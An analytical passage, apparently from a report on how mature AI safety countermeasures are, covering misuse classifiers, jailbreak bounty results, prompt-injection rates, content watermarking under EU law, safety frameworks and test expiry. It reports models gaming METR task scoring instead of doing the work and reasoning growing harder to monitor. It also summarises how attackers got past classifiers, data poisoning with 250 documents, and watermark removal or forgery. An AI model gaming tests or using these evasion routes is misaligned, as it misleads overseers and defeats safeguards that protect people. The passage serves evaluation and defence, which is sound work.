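Reviewers can also look at accounts instead of single requests. Someone who sends 200 ordinary requests a month will set off one false alarm on average. If false alarms were random, fewer than one such user in 250 would set off five or more, while someone who sent 20 harmful requests would set off about 19 alerts. In practice, some legitimate users, such as toxicology students, will trigger the filter repeatedly, so repeated alerts justify a closer look but don't prove bad intent.

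How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after a user is flagged. A refused answer is a small annoyance for most people, but a company that reported every flagged user to the police would seriously harm thousands of innocent people.

### Anthropic's filters, from prototype to everyday use

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic developed to stop its model Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of what the filters should allow and block. AI models use it to write many sample conversations to train the filters. The output filter checks each answer as it appears and can cut it off partway.

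The researchers were most worried about universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a field. They invited 405 people to look for one in a prototype and offered up to $15,000. Participants had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 of those invited actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, and none found a universal jailbreak.

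One report seemed to have succeeded, but only because a software error let some text through after the filter had flagged it. A filter can work as designed and still fail because of the system around it. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the automatic scoring rather than in the filter.

The prototype was unusable because it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's website. The researchers then built a cheaper version that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that in a test with 10,000 computer-generated attacks, the filters cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which is too few to rule out chance. Computing costs rose by 23.7 percent.

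The filter that survived 3,000 hours of attack refused 44 percent of traffic. The very low refusal rate came from an improved version, which those attackers did not test. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the original, broader set of weapons, it refused about 1.74 percent of traffic.

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a filtered model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants put in about 3,700 hours. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack because participants learned at once whether an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout. But a real attacker can take longer than a week.

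Anthropic ran two more invitation-only tests that May (Anthropic, 2025). The second began on 22 May and targeted the filters on its new model, Claude Opus 4. The company now has a standing programme that rewards people for finding universal jailbreaks of its deployed systems. The programme also tests whether the company's monitoring detects the attacks, a question the contest left open. Detection matters because it is the first step in responding to an attack.

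### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing of the 2025 generation exposed 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. Four of these let attackers get answers to every test question with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Attackers took advantage of the old filters judging the question and the answer separately, whereas the new system looks at both together.

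The system first screens every conversation with a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers a model produces internally, so it takes almost no extra compute. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

Anthropic tested the system on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, where it scored conversations without acting on them. It flagged 0.05 percent of the conversations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds roughly 1 percent more computation.

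| Version | Result of attacks | Effect on live traffic | Added computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | No universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours | Refused about 44% | High |
| Chemical-weapons version, 2025 | Success rate cut from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests | Refused 0.38 percentage points more than without filters | 23.7% |
| Successor, 2026 | One serious weakness and no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours | Flagged 0.05% | About 1% |

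The reduction in computing cost is the clearest improvement. The company says the refusal rate fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. However, Cunningham and colleagues also report a rate of 0.073 percent for the older generation on live traffic, from which the drop is only about 32 percent. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

The evidence that the new system is harder to break is also weaker than it looks. Attackers made 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. At the older generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time, assuming the attempts were independent. Attackers hired through a reward programme may also miss weaknesses. In one of the intermediate designs, they found no universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's, but experts outside the programme did find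 universal jailbreaks, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

A shadow deployment is a cheap and safe way to measure a filter's false alarms and cost. But it can't reveal workarounds, because users have no reason to look for them when the filter doesn't block anyone.

### Google DeepMind's probes

Google DeepMind developed similar probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that this work informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. Using a second language model to check every request can be very expensive, and the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much.

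Probes that did well on short requests could fail on long ones. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole request missed 14 percent of short attacks but 99 percent of attacks buried in very long prompts, some the length of several books. Training a better design on long prompts solved most of the problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The researchers then found designs that learned from short prompts and still worked on long ones. The one they chose for further tests missed 3 percent of the long attacks.

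When setting the alert threshold, the researchers counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which makes sense when attacks are rare. They gave much less weight to false alarms on harmless security questions, which look much like attacks. The probe they chose wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of ordinary coding requests but 6.7 percent of short, harmless security questions. Many of the false alarms would therefore affect people who defend computer systems.

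Even a false-positive rate of 0.7 percent is too high for a probe to work alone. If one request in 100,000 were an attack, the probe would raise more than 750 false alarms for each true one. The researchers therefore tested a two-step system, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the rest to a language model. When the probe passed on about 8 percent of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the margins of error were wide.

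These error rates come from prepared test sets, some of them based on real traffic, so they don't measure how many attacks the probes stop in public use. The chosen probe missed 9 percent of short, straightforward attacks, but 42 percent of attacks that another AI model had reworded. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

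### What happens when attackers try again

A misuse filter mainly defends against users with bad intentions. In prompt injection, the user is usually innocent, and someone else hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent may obey when it reads them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers who get ten tries succeed about half the time.

If each try were independent, a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries would mean about a 6.7 percent chance on each try. A laboratory that allowed one try per attack could then report that the system resists 93 percent of attacks, even though an attacker with ten tries would get through half the time.

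Newer models resist these attacks better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to hidden instructions in outside content rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent in the company's own tests. The table shows what these rates would mean for a persistent attacker, again assuming independent tries.

| Resistance per try | Chance of a success in ten tries | Tries for an even chance of success |
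|---|---|---|
| 96.23% | 32% | About 18 |
| 99.79% | 2% | About 330 |

This is a large improvement, but 330 tries may take an automated attacker very little time. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their tries aren't independent. OpenAI tested the model against the kind of automated attacker it had trained the model to resist, and a different kind might do better. The result isn't directly comparable with the one in the *International AI Safety Report* because the tests differed. A pilot could measure how many tries an attacker gets before somebody notices, which is missing from these results.

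### GPT-6 Astra's restricted cyber functions

A developer can also reduce misuse by limiting who can use a function. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it would first give the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of "alpha testers", then widen access through Daybreak, its programme for people who defend computer systems. Fortune (2026) described the first group as "only a handful of partners".

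Such a programme is needed partly because of false alarms. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading AI models. Daybreak lets approved users work with fewer filters. Its conditions include identity checks, monitoring and limits on approved uses, according to The Next Web. The safeguard therefore relies more on vetting users than on judging each request.

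The release looks like a pilot because it had a small group of users and a plan to expand. It is less clear what OpenAI intended to learn. In the announcement, OpenAI predicted that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it wanted, and promised to keep adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so it probably measured false alarms. But it set no target for them in the announcement and didn't say what result would lead it to widen access or end the trial. OpenAI may have had internal criteria, but outsiders can't check the results against them.

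A handful of trusted partners can show whether the functions are useful and how often safeguards interrupt legitimate work. But the partners are unlikely to include a criminal, so working with them doesn't test whether the vetting would keep one out. OpenAI could test the vetting by having a red team apply under false identities and counting how many applications succeed. It could also stage the theft of an approved account and measure how long the monitoring takes to detect it.

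Measuring the programme's benefits also requires a comparison. If more companies qualified than OpenAI could admit at once, it could admit them in random order and compare how many flaws the early and late groups fixed before the late group joined. Publishing the criteria first would be particularly useful here because OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result. Fortune reports that the company sees sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue.

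OpenAI followed up on 5 November with a specialised model for Daybreak users. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits researchers set. The launch shows that the company was willing to go further, but success in the pilot is only one possible reason. A proper assessment would need the testers' false-alarm rates and a record of any misuse.

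### Whether the organisation is ready

A countermeasure can succeed in a pilot and then fail at the next organisation because nobody there can run it. Andrew Webster and John Gardner studied this problem in regenerative medicine, which uses living cells and tissues as treatments. In *Aligning technology and institutional readiness* (2019), they argue that technology readiness levels should be paired with an assessment of institutional readiness, meaning whether the adopting organisation can use the technology. Even if a cell therapy worked well in trials, a hospital may need new storage, trained staff and a way to pay for it. Their approach also considers whether the organisation wants the technology, can judge its value and can keep using it.

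An organisation that adopts a misuse filter needs people to read alerts, rules for closing accounts, and someone to retrain the filter when attackers get around it. Cunningham and colleagues credit separate groups of people with developing the probes, attacking the system and building the infrastructure that runs it. A start-up with ten employees could not copy that arrangement, even if Anthropic gave it the software.

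Some organisations can't install the best filters. A probe reads a model's internal numbers, and a company that rents a model over the internet normally can't access them. It has to rely on the provider's filters or add its own classifier for the text going in and out. A company that runs an openly available model on its own computers can install a probe, but may have nobody who can test it against a serious attacker.

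Misuse classifiers have reached early adoption, with a few frontier developers using them in ordinary operation. The classifiers only partly meet the requirement for outside checks. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested versions of Anthropic's classifiers by attacking them, but most of the published figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic and Google each developed the classifiers they rely on, so their experience is weak evidence of how well a classifier would work at a company that had to run it without the people who developed it.

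## Scaling and mainstream use, with content labelling as the example

Two gates remain after early adoption, and both concern how widely a countermeasure is used. A published standard, a lower price or a law can extend its use beyond the volunteers who adopted it first.

| Gate | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| Into scaling | Organisations that didn't develop it use it in ordinary operation. They can buy it or follow a standard. Checks on their versions show that it still works. |
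| Into mainstream use | Most of those who could use it do so by default. It covers most of the risk it is meant for. Somebody notices when it is missing and can demand an explanation. |

Neither gate asks for proof that the countermeasure reduces harm, because effectiveness needs its own rating.

### Eighty percent of what?

US regulators could follow the spread of electronic stability control by counting new cars. AI countermeasures rarely have such an obvious unit to count.

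Suppose ten companies offer image generators, and eight of them start marking their pictures as AI-made. The other two release free models that anyone can download and change. People who want to deceive others prefer those models because the pictures carry no mark. One month's figures (all invented) might look like this:

| What is counted | Total | Covered by marking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 8 | 80% |
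| Models | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| Pictures | 100 million | 95 million | 95% |
| Harmful pictures | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Harmful pictures still marked when people see them | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The last figure is lower because social media sites remove many marks when they process uploads. A trade association could truthfully announce that marking covers 95 percent of pictures, but a regulator worried about deception should start from 30 percent and check how many of those marks reach viewers.

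### Signed records

Developers mark AI-made content in two main ways. One is to attach a signed record of where the file came from. The leading standard for this is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which maintains it. It works in four steps:

1. When somebody creates or edits a picture, the software writes a short record, for example that an AI model generated it and when.
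2. The software computes a fingerprint of the picture and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links the key to the company that holds it.
4. The viewer's software computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature. If anyone has altered the picture or the record, the two no longer match.

The provenance record is stored in the same file as the picture, but a screenshot doesn't copy it, so a missing record doesn't show where a picture came from. A valid signature shows who signed the picture, but not that the scene was real, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a screen. In 2025 a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign a picture it had not taken, and Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates.

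### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content itself. Google's SynthID changes an image's pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a trained detector recognises. The watermark can survive a screenshot and moderate compression.

A text watermark slightly changes the model's choice of words. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic will put one in future Claude models. It adds no hidden characters, and nobody can use it to trace a text to a particular person or chat.

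In a simplified version, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, differently at each position in the text. About 50 percent of the words in ordinary writing will be green. When several words would do equally well, the model favours green ones, so 60 percent of its words are green. Anyone with the key can count the green words and calculate how often ordinary writing would contain that many by chance.

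| Length | Green words in a typical watermarked text | Chance that ordinary text has as many |
|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 30 | About 10% |
| 200 words | 120 | About 0.3% |
| 1,000 words | 600 | Less than one in a billion |

Short texts don't contain enough evidence for a reliable result. Even with 200-word answers, a university that checked 10,000 honest ones with this threshold would wrongly flag about 30 students. SynthID's method for text is more elaborate, but it also compares word choices with what chance would produce. If another model rewords the text, much of the pattern disappears.

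### From the camera to the viewer

Cameras can also label genuine photographs as they take them. Leica began selling the first camera with built-in C2PA signing in 2023, and Google's Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, sign every photo they take. If most genuine photographs carried a signed record of their origin, viewers could be more suspicious of those without one, but most cameras in use are too old to add it.

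Large platforms labelled AI-generated content before any EU rule required it. Hamit (2026), in *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect*, reports TikTok's claim that it has labelled more than 3 billion videos, using creators' disclosures, detection systems, signed records and watermarks. That figure doesn't show what share of AI-made videos were labelled. Meta adds an "AI Info" label on Facebook and Instagram when it detects a standard mark or a user declares one.

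Independent tests have tried to measure how much AI-made content platforms label. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches a C2PA record, and uploaded it to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about where the video came from, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look. That year Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted more than 500 AI-made images and videos on five large platforms, which labelled only about 30 percent of them.

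Both tests used content from well-known generators, much of it marked, so they probably overstate how well the system works as a whole. They also predate the EU's rules, and platforms may have improved since. Repeating them would be inexpensive and more informative than another count of companies that have promised to add marks.

A label also has to be noticeable. The EU has designed three icons for AI-made and AI-altered content. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) reports that, in tests with users in several countries, versions with a word such as "modified" were clearer and easier to notice than versions without one.

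### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers (the companies that supply AI systems) to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text so that software can detect it. Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (able to work with other companies' systems), but only "as far as this is technically feasible". Deployers (the organisations and professionals that use AI systems) must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

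| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Marking by systems new to the market, and visible labelling by deployers |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by systems that were on the market before August |
| 2 February 2027 | Detectors from different signatories of the code of practice must work together |

The delay for older systems comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Nation Thailand's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2* lists China, South Korea, India and some US states among the places that have developed or begun to enforce similar rules.

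A voluntary code of practice turns the article's four adjectives into instructions. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, accept that no single technique usually meets all four requirements, so they ask for at least two layers of marking. Under the code, a company whose image generator went on sale in 2025 should have had the following in place by 2 December 2026:

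- a digitally signed record in each file, stating that the content is AI-made
- an invisible watermark in the picture itself
- a detector for both marks, free to use in most cases
- terms of use that forbid customers to remove the record on purpose
- documented tests of how well all this works

Plain text can't carry a record, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). Companies may restrict their text detectors to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, because the results can mislead, as in the case of the 30 students who were wrongly flagged.

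The code doesn't specify a technology for the signed record, but IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, says only C2PA fits the description. The February deadline concerns watermarks. A fact-checker with a suspicious picture currently has to upload it to each AI company's detector. Signatories can solve this by, for example, running a shared detector or putting a readable "signpost" in the picture that shows which detector to use.

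A company can comply without signing the code. The European Commission has accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, but signing it isn't conclusive proof. Companies that use other methods must show national authorities that those methods are adequate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies can rely on their own tests, which the authorities may review.

Counting signatures has the same denominator problem. On 18 November 2026 the European Commission listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. They include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, but also Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council. Each counts as one signatory, whatever its size. The list does not include xAI, Midjourney, Stability AI or ByteDance. The law also covers their systems if they offer them in the EU, so their absence isn't evidence that they leave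 their pictures unmarked.

The duties also leave two gaps between the generator and the viewer. The code only encourages platforms to preserve signed records, although the tests of uploads suggest that many labels fail to appear there. People who use AI for purely personal purposes also don't have to label what they make. A teenager who fakes a video of a classmate therefore has no duty under Article 50 to say so, though other laws may apply. The provider still has to mark the file, but the classmate's friends will learn nothing from the mark unless an app reads it and shows a label.

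Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026), dated 4 December, advises businesses to check whether they have suitable marks and labels. The duty had by then applied to older systems for two days. No regulator seems to have published how many comply.

### Open models and broken marks

Marking works best when one company controls the model from start to finish. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. If separate software adds the watermark, the user can remove that step. Early users of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, could switch off its watermark by changing a line of code. Building the watermark into the model makes it harder to remove, but further training can weaken it.

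The code makes some allowance for this. Providers of open-source models must still mark their output, but they only have to advise users in the documentation against removing the signed records, whereas other providers must forbid it. A stricter rule would be hard to enforce against millions of anonymous users and might discourage companies from publishing models that researchers value.

The gap matters because capable open models are easy to get. A November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed models. Modified open image generators had also become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, so the share of pictures from companies that mark their output is nearly irrelevant to that harm.

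Even when a company marks all its content, the marks can be lost. Bengio and colleagues warn that people can remove, degrade or forge them with fairly simple processing. Forgery worries people less than removal but could be as harmful. If someone adds an AI watermark to a genuine photograph of a crime, the culprit can cite the detector's result to claim the photograph is fake.

Developers could also try to recognise unmarked AI content from its appearance. Bontcheva and colleagues judged these forensic methods too immature to meet the law's requirements, so the code leaves them optional.

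### Where labelling stands on the ladder

The parts of the labelling system are at different stages. Signed records have reached the scaling stage. Camera makers, software companies and AI developers use the same open standard, and one company's software can check another's record. Image watermarks are close to that stage, but each developer has a separate detector, which makes them less useful to outsiders. Text watermarks are in early adoption at best. Google has used one in Gemini since 2024, and other large developers are only now following, because of the law.

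None of the three is in mainstream use. The law now gives someone the power to demand an explanation when a mark is missing, which is one of the requirements for mainstream use, and large commercial generators in the EU may soon mark pictures by default. But the upload tests and the popularity of open models for some of the worst uses suggest that marks address only a small part of the harm.

### Do labels reduce harm?

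A label could reduce harm by making people less likely to believe or share something false. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested the effect on belief by showing headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An AI label made a headline seem less accurate, even when it was true or written by a person. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

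A label that lowers trust in true and false claims alike protects some readers from lies but discourages others from believing accurate news. Uuk relays a remark by Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-made. If that's right, honest publishers have a reason to avoid labels, and so do platforms that earn money from engagement.

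Labels may also do little against persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. Some readers were told that AI had written the text, some that a human expert had, and others were told nothing. The arguments shifted people's views by about the same amount in each group. This is consistent with the headline study, because readers can judge an argument on its merits but usually have to take a headline on trust.

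Incomplete labelling may backfire. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found in *The Implied Truth Effect* that when some false headlines carried a warning, people rated the false headlines without one as more accurate. The warnings were about whether headlines were true, not whether AI had been used, so the result may not fully apply to AI labels. But in the invented example, 90 percent of harmful pictures have no visible mark, and these could become more convincing if viewers come to expect a label on every fake.

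Labels offer little protection against harms that depend little on whether people believe the content is real. A victim of AI-made intimate images can suffer even when everyone knows the images are fake. The EU addressed that problem separately with a ban on AI systems that make such images, which took effect on 2 December. In a phone scam with a cloned voice, the audio may contain a mark, but the customer gets no warning unless the phone company or bank checks for it. The criminal can also use software that adds no mark.

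No published study seems to have shown that labelling has reduced fraud, false beliefs about elections or any other harm outside an experiment. This could be because there has been too little research or because labelling has no effect. Platforms could find out by withholding labels from a control group, at least where the law doesn't require every viewer to see them.

### Safety frameworks: adoption and substance

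Labelling spread through technical standards and law, while frontier safety frameworks, another countermeasure, spread mainly through companies publishing their own. A framework describes the tests a developer will run and the safeguards it will add as its models become more capable. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later.

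Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. That is 60 percent of the 20 companies that had promised one, but a smaller share of all companies training advanced models, some of which never made the promise. The number has probably risen since. California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework since January 2026, and Illinois will from 2028. No newer comparable count appears to be public.

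The number of frameworks does not measure their quality. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have reached only 52 percent. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept or which model abilities would make it pause development.

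These scores depend on standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have decades of accident data. AI developers could reasonably reply that nobody can yet calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to set a numerical limit. The assessment also rates only what companies have written down, and they may do more or less than that. But the missing pause thresholds are harder to excuse, because a company doesn't need exact probabilities to decide in advance what would make it stop.

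Some frameworks also include a "marginal-risk" clause, which indicates that the company might release unsafe models if its competitors do. Uuk reports that in July 2026 the EU's AI Office told signatories of its code for general-purpose AI that they could invoke such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence. A company can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it dropped a promise to pause.

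Frameworks have therefore spread much further than their quality justifies. The Illinois audits could widen this gap, because they will check whether a company follows its own framework, and a framework that promises very little is the easiest to follow.

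## When a countermeasure's rating has to be lowered

A company weakens a countermeasure when it drops a promise from its safety framework, but NASA's scale can't be used to record a loss of readiness, as Héder pointed out. Each level describes something engineers have achieved, such as making a prototype work in a relevant environment, so a technology that becomes obsolete, as SHA-1 did, keeps the level it reached.

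An AI countermeasure can become less ready because the model changes, attackers find new methods, or the organisation stops doing what it promised. This can happen while its use is still spreading.

### Models that outgrow the test

Tests of what a model can do are a countermeasure because developers use the results to decide which safeguards the model needs. METR's time-horizon tests are among the best known. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and times them. METR then has a model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed in about half its attempts at tasks that take a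 person two hours, however long the model takes.

To locate that crossing point, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, which is too few for the strongest models. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May 2026 METR added a notice that results above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. This downgrade was well designed because it applied only where evidence was lacking, and the test still works for weaker models.

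Cheating adds to the uncertainty, because models sometimes pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. One 2026 model scored 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted such attempts. If a safety framework had required extra safeguards at 40 hours, the model would have needed them under two of the three counts.

METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline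 above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The new tasks should raise the ceiling, but the results may be harder to repeat because the human times for the longest tasks are estimates and people have to judge some of the answers.

Other safeguards can weaken in the same way. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its models' written reasoning had become harder to monitor, so a rating for this monitoring can't simply carry over from older models to newer ones.

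A model can also change after its release, when a customer fine-tunes it (trains it further on new data). Bengio and colleagues describe models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code. A safety test of the original model provides little evidence about how such a fine-tuned version will behave.

### Attackers who find new methods

Later testing exposed serious weaknesses in Anthropic's 2025 misuse classifiers, although the model they protected had not changed. The classifiers could still screen ordinary traffic as well as before, so assessors should have lowered only the security score.

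Attackers have many chances to find such weaknesses. In one crowd-sourced study cited by Bengio and colleagues, participants carried out more than 60,000 successful prompt injections. Another study found that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model misbehave when it receives a particular phrase, regardless of the model's size. Bengio and colleagues see some evidence that getting around safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. If they're right, a safeguard with a fixed budget will lose readiness over time, however well its staff work.

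### A company that withdraws its promise

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped that pledge. Under the new version, the company would have to pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic argued that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while less careful ones carried on. Critics saw the change as evidence that companies abandon voluntary pledges when keeping them hurts their business. The new condition also removes the duty to pause when competition is closest, which is when a company has most reason to skimp on safety.

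A pledge to pause regardless of what competitors do had been in force at one company, Anthropic, but after February it was only a proposal. Its rating therefore has to fall, even if Anthropic was right to make the change. The rest of the policy needs a separate rating because the revision also added new duties, including regular risk reports.

METR's access to Anthropic rests on a promise too, so a rating that relies on it should fall if the company ends it.

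### Expiry dates, triggers, logs and fallbacks

In Lavin and colleagues' scheme, a system goes back to an earlier level when its developers change a component. Assessors also need a procedure for changes outside the system. Each rating should have an expiry date, a list of events that trigger an early retest, a log of changes and a fallback.

Suppose the bank from the earlier example hired its red team, raised the voice detector's security score to 7 and dropped the security questions for callers the detector clears. Its log might look like this (all the details are invented):

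| Date | Security level | Reason | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 7, expires 1 June | Red team rarely gets through with two cloning programs | Drops the questions |
| 20 April | Suspended | A better cloning program goes on sale | Brings the questions back |
| 4 May | 3 | Clones from the new program fool the detector in 40 of 100 test calls | Keeps the questions |
| 30 June | 7, expires 30 August | Retrained detector passes a new red-team test | Drops the questions again |

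Once a rating expires, it should count as unknown until somebody renews it. GAO's experts said ratings stay useful for one to six months. If the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold in six months, so the rating of a safeguard that depends on the model's abilities should expire near the short end of that range. A year is too long even for a general survey. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explained why the *International AI Safety Report* needed an update after nine months. In that time, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, had risen from about 5 to 25 percent.

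Triggers should be events that people can recognise without argument. For a misuse filter, they could include a new model, a published attack, a cut in the number of staff who read alerts, or an incident like the one at Hugging Face. A change in a company's policy or ownership should trigger a review of its promises. Anthropic's recent stock market listing is an example, since new shareholders may want different things from the old ones.

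Some important triggers are hard to measure. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez describes a threshold that Anthropic has set for itself. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.) Anthropic will reach the threshold when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

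In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the line. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company checking, and estimated that by October progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic seems to have crossed the line already, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most convincing.

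A trigger based on an uncertain estimate needs a rule, written beforehand, for what to do when the estimate's range includes the threshold. Acting when the best estimate reaches the threshold is safer than waiting for the low end of the range to reach it. If Anthropic waited for the low end of METR's range to reach 2, the best estimate would by then be about 3, assuming the ratio between them stayed the same.

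Retests take time, and METR, for example, needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and has skipped some prominent ones. METR (2026) recalculated the scores of only 14 of 33 models when it switched to a larger set of tasks. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed major changes to the testing software. The bank therefore suspends the rating in its log as soon as the trigger occurs, because the old score would otherwise remain in force for the two weeks when it is least reliable.

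A public log shows how long ratings usually last. METR keeps one for its time horizons, which includes a March 2026 correction to its calculations. If a company's log showed that three in ten of its ratings fell within six months, and they fell at a steady rate, about one in nine would fall within two months. The company could use this record to set expiry dates. It would also have to avoid punishing staff who report a failure, or the log would stay empty.

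The fallback has to be ready before anyone needs it. The bank can go back to security questions only if staff still know how to use them and the answers on file are current. An AI company's fallback might be to limit a risky function to approved users or withdraw it. If the fallback relies on the same classifier as the safeguard it replaces, one new attack could defeat both.

### Nine doublings in three years

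Retesting can keep a rating current, but some countermeasures may take so long to develop that they are outdated by the time they are ready. Suppose a safeguard takes three years to get from prototype to wide use, and the length of tasks that models can do doubles every four months. That length would double nine times, so models that could do one-hour tasks at the start could do 512-hour tasks by the end, or about 13 weeks of full-time work. Safeguards that require new features inside chips would take even longer.

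This calculation extends a trend and isn't a forecast. Nor does it mean models would be 512 times as dangerous or that every countermeasure would fail. A duty to report incidents may work much as before, but a program that monitors an agent's actions would have to follow far longer and more complicated tasks.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Growth in task length |
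|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 12 | 4,096 times |
| 4 months | 9 | 512 times |
| 7 months | About 5 | About 35 times |
| 12 months | 3 | 8 times |

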